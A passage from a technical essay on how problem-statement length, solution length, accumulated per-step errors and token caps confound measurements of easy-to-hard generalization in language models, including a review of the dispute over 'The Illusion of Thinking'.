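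The results don't rule out an interaction between length and depth either. Two language models independently drew up the reasoning steps and agreed on the depth of only 65.6% of the questions. Errors in measuring depth usually make a real interaction look weaker. In many of the tasks, most questions also have the same depth, which leaves little to compare. Qin and colleagues found that length lowers accuracy more when the relevant passages are scattered, by 2.01 points compared with 1.13 when they aren't. Levy and colleagues also found a larger drop when padding separated the two facts.

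The two studies also measured different things. Rodionov and colleagues added text to fixed problems and defined difficulty by how often the model failed. Qin and colleagues compared different questions about different documents and defined difficulty by the number of dependent steps. The results from Gupta and colleagues don't settle the question, because they didn't vary the difficulty of the target problem along with the amount of distracting text. CogniLoad, a puzzle benchmark with separate settings for length and difficulty, allows that test.

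### One length correction doesn't fit all problems

If length costs more on hard problems than on easy ones, the two effects interact, and the size of the "length effect" depends on where the researcher measures it. Suppose a model has these accuracies:

| | Short statements | Long statements | Loss from length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy problems | 90% | 86% | 4 points |
| Hard problems | 60% | 48% | 12 points |

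A benchmark in which every easy problem is short and every hard one is long would show an accuracy gap of 42 points (90 − 48). A researcher who pads the easy problems finds that length lowers accuracy by 4 points and attributes the other 38 to difficulty. Another who shortens the hard problems finds that length lowers accuracy by 12 points and attributes the other 30 to difficulty. Both calculations are right, because the gap between easy and hard problems is 38 points when the statements are long and 30 when they are short.

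Length can lower accuracy most on medium problems even if it makes every problem harder by the same amount. In the logistic models that Qin and colleagues and Kordi and colleagues used, a fixed increase in difficulty has the most effect on problems that a model solves about half the time. Suppose padding lowers z by 0.5 for every problem. A problem that the model solved 95% of the time drops 3 points to 92%, one at 50% drops 12 points to 38%, and one at 10% drops 4 points to 6%. The logistic curve alone could explain part of the concentration on medium problems that Rodionov and colleagues found. Adjusting accuracy by a fixed number of points for length will therefore correct some problems too much and others too little.

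Statement length can also affect SGR. The Olmo-3 experiment shows that training can change how a model responds to a long input, so hard training problems might help partly by giving the model practice with longer statements. This is more likely when the problems come with documents than when their statements differ by a few dozen words.

### How large the effect is at ordinary lengths

Most problems in GSM8K and MATH are a few sentences long, shorter than the shortest inputs that Levy and colleagues used. The closest evidence suggests that length has a small effect on accuracy. When Gupta and colleagues added nine other word problems to an arithmetic problem, average accuracy fell from 89.3% to 87.8%. The added problems made the text about ten times as long, so accuracy fell by about half a point per doubling. With 49 extra problems, the total loss was 14 points.

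Cabrera and colleagues found failure rates about 8 points higher for each doubling of statement length, if their logarithms are natural ones. The comparison is rough because they used different models and different, much harder problems. But it suggests that most of the increase they found comes from what the extra words describe, such as further conditions to satisfy, rather than from the number of words.

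Rodionov and colleagues found that adding just a few hundred irrelevant tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning on MATH by 18%. This may only remove needless checking on easy problems, but it could lower accuracy on hard ones. Their test of hard problems used the full 64,000 tokens, so it doesn't show how much a few hundred would lower accuracy.

The order of sentences in a problem statement can affect accuracy more than its length. Gupta and colleagues mixed together the sentences of ten word problems without adding any new ones. Average accuracy on the target problem fell from 89.5% to 55.1%, a much larger drop than 49 extra problems caused. If hard problems tend to present their conditions in a less convenient order, matching them to easy problems by word count would not remove that difference.

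Among the models in these studies, Gemini 3 Flash Preview was affected least. It lost no accuracy on GPQA and at most a little on olympiad problems after 64,000 tokens. Qin and colleagues estimated that its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored slightly higher on longer documents when the relevant passages were close together. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, lost only 1.5 points when Gupta and colleagues added 49 word problems, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 30.5.

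A model may handle added length well on one task but not on another. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the analogy puzzles fell from 98% to 50% with 19 extra sets of examples. Gupta and colleagues also tested it, along with Qwen3-32B, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on questions about legal contracts and scientific papers. Adding text from other documents of the same kind lowered the average score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, by 27 points for contracts and 22 for papers. The length of the statement therefore probably explains little of the drop from easy to hard for a recent model on short mathematics problems, but it could explain much of the drop on questions about long documents, even for models as strong as these.

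## Solutions longer than any seen in training

A model trained only on easy problems has usually seen only short solutions. On a hard problem, it may have to repeat familiar steps many more times than it did in training. Length generalization means success on inputs or outputs longer than any seen in training, and models often lack it even when each step is trivial. A model may lose track of which step it is on at positions it never trained on, stop too soon, or make a small error at one step and carry it through to the answer.

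### Procedures that work only at familiar lengths

Parity is the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A person can solve it by reading from left to right and keeping a running answer that flips at every 1. The rule is the same at every digit, so someone who learned it on strings of 20 digits can apply it to strings of 40.

A model can get every 20-digit string right without learning this rule. Training favours any computation that gives correct answers at the training lengths, and this rule is not the only one. The model might instead count all the 1s at once and learn which totals are odd, which works only for totals it has seen.

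In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) found failures of this kind in models with 244 million to 64 billion parameters. They trained the models on parity strings of 10 to 21 digits and on short programs that set variables to true or false. Accuracy was nearly perfect at the training lengths and fell quickly beyond them, and the largest model did little better than the smallest.

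They also varied the number of 1s while keeping every string at 30 digits. The number of 1s in the training strings ranged from 10 to 20. The model scored 100% within that range but averaged no better than chance on strings with fewer or more 1s. Since strings with fewer 1s need fewer flips, the model was failing on unfamiliar cases rather than harder ones.

A transformer, the design behind most language models, performs a fixed number of operations for each token it writes, many of them in parallel. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) conjectured that a transformer tends to extend a procedure to longer inputs when a short program made of such operations solves the task at every length.

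The small transformers they trained fitted this pattern. A model trained to count through up to 50 numbers could count through 100 almost perfectly. Models also handled longer inputs when sorting, finding the most common symbol and copying strings without repeated symbols. But on parity and addition, accuracy was no better than chance for examples only five tokens longer than those in training.

The model also failed to copy strings longer than those in training when they used only two distinct symbols. When all the symbols differ, it can look in the original for the last symbol it wrote and write the one that follows. When symbols repeat, it has to track its exact position. A person would find the two-symbol strings no harder to copy, so human ratings of difficulty would not reflect this difference.

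The format of the solution matters too. Zhou and colleagues had models write sums from the last digit to the first, so that each carry was ready when needed. They also labelled the digits so that the models could match them up. After training on numbers of more than 40 digits, most of the models added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when the carries ran through the whole sum.

Newer work still finds these failures. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that transformers performed at or near chance on sequences twice as long as those in training, with and without a chain of thought. According to *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026), model size and the number of training examples often do not determine whether a model generalizes to new lengths.

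### Positions outside the trained range

A transformer usually relies on a position encoding to track the order of tokens. A long solution, like a long problem statement, can involve distances between tokens that never occurred in training. At the fortieth step, for example, the model may have to attend to a token further back than any training example required.

Anil and colleagues tested this explanation on models that wrote out the running parity at each step. They added dummy tokens so that every example had the same total length and the digit needed at each step was always the same distance away. The padding raised accuracy on longer strings, but the models still made many errors. Without padding, the models got even the first few steps of long strings wrong, although they could do the same steps in short strings. Anil and colleagues concluded that the main problem was distraction by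 the extra digits.

Zhou and colleagues packed several examples into each training text and shifted them along it, so that their models practiced at every position. The models still failed on parity and addition problems longer than those in training when the problems were written in their ordinary formats, so unfamiliar positions explain only part of the failure.

A theoretical result suggests why labels help. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) studied which problems transformers can learn from short chains of thought and still solve when the chains are longer. They found that, with standard position encodings and a fixed vocabulary, transformers can do this only for problems in a class called TC0, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve. The limit disappears if the vocabulary can grow with the problem.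 The model can then use "signpost" tokens to mark places in its working, and these also improved length generalization in experiments.

Training settings also affect how well a model handles inputs longer than those it trained on. Anil and colleagues found that models differing only in settings such as the learning rate could have nearly the same loss at the training lengths but differ widely on longer inputs. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026), transformers trained in the usual way handled longer inputs best after about 12,000 to 28,000 training steps and then got worse. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, greatly reduced this decline. A single training run could therefore make easy-to-hard transfer look worse than it is, even if the model does very well on easy test problems.

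### Stopping at a familiar length

Language models end their output with a special token, which they learn to predict like any other. If every training solution ends within 20 steps, a model may learn to stop at about 20.

*The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (Newman, Hewitt and colleagues, 2020) measured how much of models' failure on longer outputs comes from having to decide when to stop. The researchers used SCAN, a dataset of artificial commands that a model translates into actions. For example, "walk left twice" becomes "turn left, walk, turn left, walk". They trained transformers on action sequences up to a certain length and tested them on longer ones, up to 48 actions. In two of the three conditions, the models were not able to end their own outputs, and the researchers ended each one at the correct length.

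| Length cutoff in training | Model chooses when to stop | Model prevented from stopping | Model trained without the end marker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 actions | 0% | 53% | 58% |
| 26 actions | 0% | 76% | 82% |
| 33 actions | 0% | 77% | 100% |
| 40 actions | 0% | 97% | 100% |

With a cutoff of 40 actions, the model could produce the right actions for 97% of the longer commands, but it scored zero when it had to choose where to stop. Models trained without the end marker usually did even better, so learning when to stop seems to have also affected how well models produced the actions. This test helps diagnose the problem but doesn't fix it, because the evaluators had to know the correct length.

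At the 22-action cutoff, much of the failure remained even when the model couldn't stop early. About 80% of the test commands at this cutoff contain a pattern such as "walk around left thrice", which takes 24 actions on its own and so never appears in training. Splitting the data by length therefore also split it by content. The same could happen in mathematics if some methods appear only in long solutions.

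Early stopping explained less of the failure in a translation experiment. Newman and colleagues trained a transformer on German–English sentence pairs with a length cutoff of 10 tokens and tested it on longer ones. Preventing it from stopping raised its score for overlap with the reference translations from 1.3 to 4.9, still far below the roughly 25 it scored on sentences of familiar length.

Models that write out their working can also stop too soon. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on multiplication with written steps. On numbers longer than those in training, most wrong answers were too short, and these often left out one or more steps. The model ends such answers itself, so raising the token cap would not help.

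### Small errors over many steps

A model can lose accuracy on long problems even if it never stops early or loses its place. If it gets each step right with probability p and any error spoils the answer, its chance of completing t steps is

P(all t steps correct) = p^t

At 98% accuracy per step, it solves 90% of 5-step problems but only 45% of 40-step ones, though no step became harder.

The formula also gives the longest solution the model can complete at a target success rate s. Setting p^t equal to s gives t = ln(s)/ln(p). The chance of success stays above 50% for 34 steps at 98% accuracy per step and for 68 steps at 99%, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length.

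Accumulated errors can lower SGR as well, although every model takes the same test. Suppose three versions of a model have these accuracies per step:

| Training | Accuracy per step | 5-step problems | 40-step problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95% | 77.4% | 12.9% |
| Easy problems | 98% | 90.4% | 44.6% |
| Hard problems | 99% | 95.1% | 66.9% |

SGR is 73% on the 5-step problems and 59% on the 40-step ones, even though easy training improves each step by the same amount in both cases. Its one-point disadvantage per step grows to 22 points over 40 steps. A lower SGR on longer problems therefore doesn't necessarily mean that easy training left out a skill those problems require.

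The calculation assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that the model never repairs a mistake. If errors cluster in certain problems, it underestimates the success rate. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of the problems and gets 96% of steps right on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is still 98%, but it solves 60% of 40-step problems instead of the predicted 45%. Repairing mistakes also raises the success rate, while a decline in accuracy during a solution lowers it.

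Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether accuracy declines in this way. They separated execution (carrying out a series of steps) from planning (deciding what the steps should be). Each model received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the researchers gave the model a word, and it had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model didn't need to plan or recall any facts.

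All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But by the fifteenth turn, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B without written reasoning, had made an error in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have reached that point until the sixty-ninth. The models made almost no errors when they were tested separately on looking up numbers and adding pairs of numbers. Most of the errors came from doing both while keeping track of the total.

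To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues wrote replacements for the models' earlier answers and varied how many were wrong. With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, which suggests that the length of the text contributed to the drop. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. A model's earlier errors make later ones more likely, an effect they call self-conditioning. Some much larger models were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but past errors still affected them.

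Self-conditioning breaks the independence assumption, but it doesn't reduce the chance of an error-free run, because such a run has no earlier mistakes to affect later steps. For tasks that allow no errors, the formula should therefore use the model's accuracy on steps with a correct history. An average over all steps would include those that follow an error and make the model look less reliable than it is. Self-conditioning does more harm on tasks where the model could still repair an early mistake, because that mistake makes further ones more likely.

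Qwen3 models that reason before each answer didn't show self-conditioning, even when every answer in the history was wrong. Reasoning also let models carry out many more steps in a single response. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while Gemini 2.5 Pro could add up 120. If the formula held exactly, these lengths would correspond to about 99.99% accuracy per step for GPT-5 and 99.81% for Gemini, a difference too small for a test of short problems to detect.

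These experiments didn't control what the models had seen in training, so they measure long execution rather than length generalization in the strict sense. They still show that accuracy can fall on longer problems even when no step requires a new idea.

### Training on the model's own longer solutions

Lee and colleagues tried to overcome the limit without giving the model correct answers to longer problems. Most of their experiments used a transformer with 14 million parameters and no position encodings. They first trained it on short problems with correct answers, then had it answer problems one size larger. They added its answers to the training data, trained it further, and repeated the process with larger problems. Half the examples in each training round came from the newest set.

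Training a model on its own answers to larger problems works only if it can already solve problems slightly larger than those it has trained on. Wrong answers also become training data and can make the next round's answers worse, which Lee and colleagues call an error avalanche. Without filtering, the model multiplied pairs of six-digit numbers with only 13.7% accuracy after seven rounds.

Lee and colleagues therefore used two filters that don't require knowing the right answer. The length filter removes outputs much shorter than the longest one in the same batch, because wrong answers are often too short. For majority voting, they trained several models from different random starting points and kept only the answers on which most of the models agreed. Requiring at least four of five models to agree raised the accuracy of the new training answers for five-digit by six-digit multiplication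 from 31% to 93.3%.

| Task | Sizes with correct answers supplied | Size reached | What grows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition, digits reversed | 1–16 digits | 100 digits | Input and output |
| Copying or reversing a string | 1–10 symbols | More than 120 symbols | Input and output |
| Addition, normal order | 1–10 digits | 70 digits | Input and output |
| Multiplication | Up to 5 × 5 digits | 10 × 10 digits | Input and output |
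| Mazes with longer paths | 1–9 moves | About 30 moves | Output only |
| Mazes with more junctions | 10–30 junctions | Larger mazes | Input only |

Reversed addition, copying and string reversal needed no filter. Normal addition used the length filter, multiplication used both filters, and the mazes used majority voting. The 10 × 10 result came from a faster schedule that added several sizes at once. For copying and reversed addition, the researchers chose the sizes for this kind of schedule by checking accuracy against known answers. Those answers would not be available for the harder problems in a real easy-to-hard setting.

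Lee and colleagues present their results on normal addition, multiplication and mazes as evidence that models generalize to harder problems as well as longer ones. But for addition and multiplication, they define difficulty by the number of digits, so difficulty can't be separated from length. The mazes come closer to separating them. Each maze is a branching network without loops, and the model must write the path from a start point to an end point.

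In the first maze experiment, the harder problems had longer solution paths, but every maze had 30 junctions, so the problem statements stayed the same length. A longer path leaves fewer junctions for side branches, and a path that uses every junction has no wrong turns. The mazes with the longest paths may therefore have been easier to search, in which case the experiment mostly tested the ability to sustain a long output.

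In the second experiment, the maze gained junctions, which could add possible wrong turns, but the path always had nine moves. Without filtering, accuracy gradually declined, which longer solutions can't explain. With majority voting, the model's new training answers stayed more than 99.7% correct. This is the paper's best evidence for generalization to harder problems, but the maze descriptions also got longer, which may have caused some of the decline without filtering.

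The method would be harder to apply to competition mathematics. A program can generate an addition problem with one more digit, but nobody has an equally reliable way to make a competition problem slightly harder. The length filter would also be risky there, because it could discard short but correct solutions to hard problems.

### Telling a length failure from a limit of transfer

When a model trained on easy problems fails on hard ones, checking its accuracy on each step can help find the cause. If it gets 98% of steps right on both short and long problems, and its overall accuracy falls about as much as p^t predicts (where p is the accuracy per step and t is the number of steps), the number of steps is enough to explain the drop. If it instead solves only 20% of 40-step problems, the formula gives an average accuracy of about 96% per step, so something other than the number of steps has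 lowered the per-step accuracy.

Anil and colleagues tested fine-tuned models on a coin-flip version of parity. A model whose fine-tuning prompts included worked examples made errors at a roughly constant rate throughout its solutions. Models fine-tuned without such examples made far more errors per step once the input was longer than in training.

A drop in accuracy per step as solutions get longer doesn't prove a limit on transfer. In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, accuracy per step fell even though every step was the same kind of lookup and addition. So although flat accuracy per step is evidence that length is the cause, another test is needed when it falls.

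The other test is to have the model do the same steps in shorter pieces. When Sinha and colleagues let Gemma3-12B see only the most recent turns, it kept the running total correct for longer. Earlier turns can be removed in this task because each new total depends only on the previous total and the next number. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a similar result for Sudoku. Each segment of reasoning stayed about as long as those in training, while the total amount of reasoning varied by orders of magnitude.

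Splitting a long solution into shorter pieces doesn't fix every kind of length failure. If accuracy is a constant 98% per step, a ten-step piece succeeds 82% of the time, and four such pieces in a row succeed 45% of the time, the same as 40 steps without a break. If splitting did raise the success rate, that would show that long text, unfamiliar positions or earlier errors had been lowering accuracy. To reduce accumulated errors, someone or something has to check the pieces. If a perfect checker allowed one independent retry of each failed piece, the success rate for all four would rise from 45% to 87%.

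The result also depends on how the researcher divides the problem, because giving the model a correct intermediate result may reveal the idea that made the problem hard. A model that then finishes the solution has shown that it can carry out the remaining steps, but not that it could have found the plan. The test works best for arithmetic and other tasks in which the plan is already known.

Zhou and colleagues found a failure that the number of digits alone can't explain. After training on normal-order addition with labelled digits, their models could add longer random numbers, where most carries affect only a few digits. But the models failed on equally long sums of 50 digits in which a carry ran through the whole number, because the first digit of the answer then depended on all the digits after it. Training on a wider mix of short and long carries, without using longer numbers, let the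 models generalize to these sums too.

One objection is that it makes no practical difference whether a model fails because a problem is hard or because its solution is long. A hard problem may need a long solution, and a model that can't complete one has failed to solve the problem. Solution length is often a mediator, meaning that harder problems cause failures partly by requiring longer solutions. In those cases, the failures due to length are part of the effect of difficulty, and anyone deciding whether to rely on the model should count them.

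The cause of a failure still matters for choosing a remedy, because practice on long easy problems may fix a failure caused by length without any labels for hard problems. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, find in theory that lengthening training examples can be exponentially more efficient than adding more of them. But practice at greater length assumes that the model already has some ability that practice can extend. Lee and colleagues found that training on multiplication without intermediate steps carried over poorly to larger numbers, which left their method with too few correct answers to build on.

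## Chains of thought cut off by a token cap

Hard problems tend to need longer chains of thought, so their chains hit the token cap more often. A model that stops too soon or makes an error partway will fail under any cap, but an experimenter can often prevent truncation by allowing more tokens.

### How a cap widens the gap

Every run either finishes, meaning that the model ends its output itself, or hits the cap. Accuracy is therefore

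accuracy = P(finished) × P(correct given finished) + P(truncated) × P(correct given truncated)

Suppose 99% of runs on easy problems finish within the token cap, but only 60% of runs on hard problems do. In both groups, 80% of finished runs are right, and truncated runs count as wrong. Accuracy is then 0.99 × 0.80, or 79%, on the easy problems and 0.60 × 0.80, or 48%, on the hard ones. The 31-point gap comes entirely from the difference in how many runs finish.

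The drop might remain without the cap, because the truncated runs might still have succeeded less often than the others. If 30% of them would have reached the right answer without the cap, accuracy on the hard problems would be 60%, and the drop would be about 20 points. The cap would then account for about 12 of the 31 points.

Even a high cap can affect hard problems more than easy ones. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports truncation rates for eight models with a cap of 32,768 tokens. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, no model hit the cap on more than 0.9% of runs. On AIME, a harder competition, the rates ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% and were at least 6.8% for all four reasoning models. Anyone who compares scores on the two datasets could therefore mistake several percentage points of truncation for difficulty.

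*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) breaks down the effect by difficulty level. It compares methods for getting an answer from reasoning cut off at a fixed token budget, using seven reasoning models and SuperGPQA, a large set of graduate-level questions. With a method called Jev and a budget of 1,500 tokens, accuracy was 69.2% on easy questions and 56.1% on hard ones, compared with 69.1% and 61.0% for full runs. The budget widened the gap between easy and hard questions from about 8 points to about 13, almost entirely by lowering accuracy on hard ones. The analysis was exploratory and included only 167 hard questions, nearly all of them in science or engineering.

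A low cap can reduce scores far more. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 62.4% with about 8,000 tokens and 31.9% with 2,048. It hit the lower cap on 93% of its runs, including nearly all those on AIME and AMC, another mathematics competition. But versions of the model trained to reason more briefly averaged 61.0% and 62.3% with outputs of about 2,000 tokens. The original model's chains of thought were therefore long partly because of how it wrote, since the problems didn't require that much text.

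Because models differ in how much they write, the same cap can create a large difficulty effect for one model and almost none for another. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) reports that Qwen-3 32B still hit a 4,096-token cap on 59.7% of GPQA-Diamond questions, while LLaMA-3.3 70B did so on only 0.5%. Low output limits can also reduce accuracy in models that can handle long texts. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports this effect both for models that can handle about 32,000 tokens and for models that can handle about 131,000.

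The second term in the formula is often close to zero, but not always. In the Qwen test with a 2,048-token cap, 7% of runs finished, yet accuracy was 32%. If both figures average over the same runs, at least 25 of the 32 points came from truncated outputs. In some of these, the model had probably stated an answer but not finished checking it.

Truncated reasoning can also be worse than none. *Broken Chains* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17% when its chain of thought was cut off at half the usual token budget, and 53% when it wrote no reasoning. A Grok model kept 80–90% accuracy with 30% of its budget, while an OpenAI model fell to between 10% and 27%. Evaluators therefore can't apply the same correction to every model.

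### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a paper from Apple, reported that reasoning models fail completely once puzzles grow beyond a certain size. It tested the models on four puzzles whose rules stay the same as the puzzles grow. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens, and each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times.

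The models solved small puzzles, but accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi collapsed at around seven or eight disks. Their reasoning got longer as the puzzles grew, then shorter as accuracy approached zero. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack reasoning abilities that generalize to more complex problems.

Adding a disk also makes the solution longer. To move n disks, the solver must move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest disk, and then move the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so n disks take at least 2^n − 1 moves.

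Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the collapse came from the experimental design and did not show a failure of reasoning. Claude Opus wrote most of the comment, and timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) quotes a later account in which Lawsen says he intended it as satire. Its objections still deserve an answer. The first was that listing every move takes too many tokens. Lawsen estimated about 10 tokens per move, which gives these totals:

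| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list the moves once | Tokens to repeat the list so far after every move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 4,960 |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 81,280 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 326,400 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 5.2 million |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 84 million |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 335 million |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 5.4 billion |

Models usually write the full list of moves only once, so the list fits within the 64,000-token cap for up to 12 disks. At eight disks, it takes up only 4% of the cap. An earlier version of the comment assumed that models repeat the growing list after every move. Seven disks would then exceed the cap, which would explain the collapse. Lawsen corrected the calculation after readers pointed out the mistake.

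The reasoning before the final list also uses tokens, and models were instructed in the prompt to write out the complete list whenever they explored a possible solution. The cap still allows 25 complete lists at eight disks and six at ten, but only one at 12. The cap could therefore have affected the largest puzzles, but it is unlikely to have caused the collapse at eight disks. Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised paper.

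Lawsen accepted that the collapse came well before the limit, but argued that models choose to stop early. In one replication posted online, a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They mostly succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, although there were too few trials to measure accuracy precisely. This shows that the models could state the procedure, but the program is a standard textbook example they may have memorized, so the test doesn't show that they could carry out the moves themselves.

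The other major objection concerned River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. When the boat seats three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the original experiment included these unsolvable puzzles and marked every attempt at them as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They stand by their conclusion because most of their models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves.

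### Failures well below the cap

The strongest reply to Lawsen is that the models made illegal moves early in their solutions. The first error typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255 at eight disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 at ten disks. A model that stopped only to save space would have left a correct but unfinished list. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from Qwen3-4B, a small model, which made an error at move 23 of a seven-disk puzzle, about 230 tokens into its list of moves at Lawsen's rate of tokens per move. It then reported the puzzle solved at move 63, although the solution takes 127.

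Later replications also found failures that the cap can't explain. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models with a cap of 30,000 tokens. No run hit the cap, but success fell to nearly zero by eight disks. They ran each test only once, so the exact point of collapse is uncertain.

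They also let Claude and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move at a time through a program that tracked the disks and blocked illegal moves. The models no longer had to write the whole solution in one response, but their accuracy collapsed on even smaller puzzles. The models often returned to an earlier position and repeated the same moves.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) shortened the output another way, by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time and starting each new request from the position it had reached. In ten trials at each size, the model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. The length of a single response therefore wasn't the main obstacle. The total number of moves could still matter, because one illegal move invalidates the whole solution.

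Their River Crossing results were very different. When they used only solvable puzzles, Gemini succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, although the solution took up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, where few sequences of moves work. A short solution can therefore be harder to find than a long one. Gemini also solved the two-seat puzzles easily, so the failures that Shojaee and colleagues found with three pairs may reflect limits of the models they tested more than limits of reasoning models in general.

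These replications support the finding that Tower of Hanoi accuracy collapsed below the token cap, but they don't necessarily show that reasoning failed. When Shojaee and colleagues gave their models an algorithm for the puzzle, accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size, so the models had trouble carrying out the steps even when they didn't need to find the plan.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested execution more directly. They kept the puzzle at ten disks, supplied a simple rule for choosing the disk to move, and asked for only the first c moves. They also labelled the disks in random order so that memorized solutions would not help. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew. Raju and Netrapalli explain this by small errors in attention that build up until the model writes a wrong token. Their formula is

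accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here r measures the noise per token, q is roughly the number of ways the model could plausibly go wrong, γ is the incomplete gamma function and Γ is the ordinary gamma function. If q is 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 moves, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. A constant error rate per move that also gave 63% at 100 moves would give 80% at 50 and 40% at 200. Accumulated noise can therefore make accuracy collapse suddenly even when the rule stays just as simple.

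The good fit across several tasks supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. Raju and Netrapalli can adjust r and q for each model and prompt, and a version that assumes errors grow differently fits about as well. Their formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, although it worked once the prompt specified the method. Steadily growing noise also doesn't easily explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10.

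If accumulated errors cause the collapse, catching them should prevent it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that handles the Tower of Hanoi one move at a time. For each move, it asks a model repeatedly, discards suspicious responses, and accepts an answer once that answer leads the others by a set number of votes. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes about a million moves. This suggests that the number of moves would not itself have stopped the models that failed at eight disks if something had caught their errors.

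The reduced reasoning on larger puzzles also remains, but its cause is less clear. Shojaee and colleagues saw it most strongly in o3-mini and less in Claude. Lawsen suggests that models avoid very long answers, which could explain some of it. But Gemini also wrote fewer tokens per request on the largest puzzles when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a fixed number of moves, so avoiding long answers can't be the whole reason. The accuracy formula counts a run in which the model gives up as finished, and raising the cap won't fix such a run.

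### Penalties for long solutions in training

Token caps also affect what a model learns. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes the attempts that earn high rewards more likely. Experimenters cap the length of each attempt to limit computation. By default, an attempt that hits the cap gets a low reward, even if its reasoning was sound. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a widely used training method, warns that this penalty adds noise and can disrupt training.

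Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard problem, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. Two attempts reach the right answer, four reach a wrong one, and the cap cuts off two that would have reached the right answer. The average reward is −0.5. Methods of this kind compare each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem, so training makes the two truncated attempts less likely. With a high enough cap, both would have earned 1, the average would have been 0, and training would have made them more likely.

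A token cap in training could bias a comparison between easy and hard training data, because solutions to hard problems hit the cap more often. Suppose that on a hard test a model scores 40% without training, 55% after easy training and 65% after hard training. SGR, the gain from easy training divided by the gain from hard training, is 15/25, or 60%. If a low cap reduces the hard-trained score to 60%, SGR rises to 15/20, or 75%. Easy training would then appear to transfer better, although its score is still 55%.

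The DAPO method offers two alternatives to the default penalty. Overlong filtering leaves truncated attempts out of the training update, so the model gets neither reward nor penalty for them. The other, soft overlong punishment, increases the penalty gradually with length. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version of it:

penalty = −c × max(0, length − L_soft) / (L_max − L_soft)

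L_soft is the length at which the penalty starts, L_max is the cap, and c sets the size of the penalty. If c is 1, L_soft is 6,000 tokens and L_max is 8,000, the penalty reduces the reward by 0.25 for a 6,500-token solution and by 1 for one that reaches the cap. So a correct long solution can still get a positive reward, but a smaller one than a correct short solution.

Neither filtering nor soft punishment removes the effect of length. Filtering discards more attempts on hard problems than on easy ones, so the model may learn mostly from problems with short solutions even if the training set contains many hard ones. In *VL Norm* (2025), neither method helped a 3-billion-parameter model learn Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Filtering produced the longest responses. Soft punishment produced the shortest, and their brevity seemed to limit what the model explored.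 These results come from one task and one model size, so they don't show which method is better for hard mathematics.

### How to check for truncation

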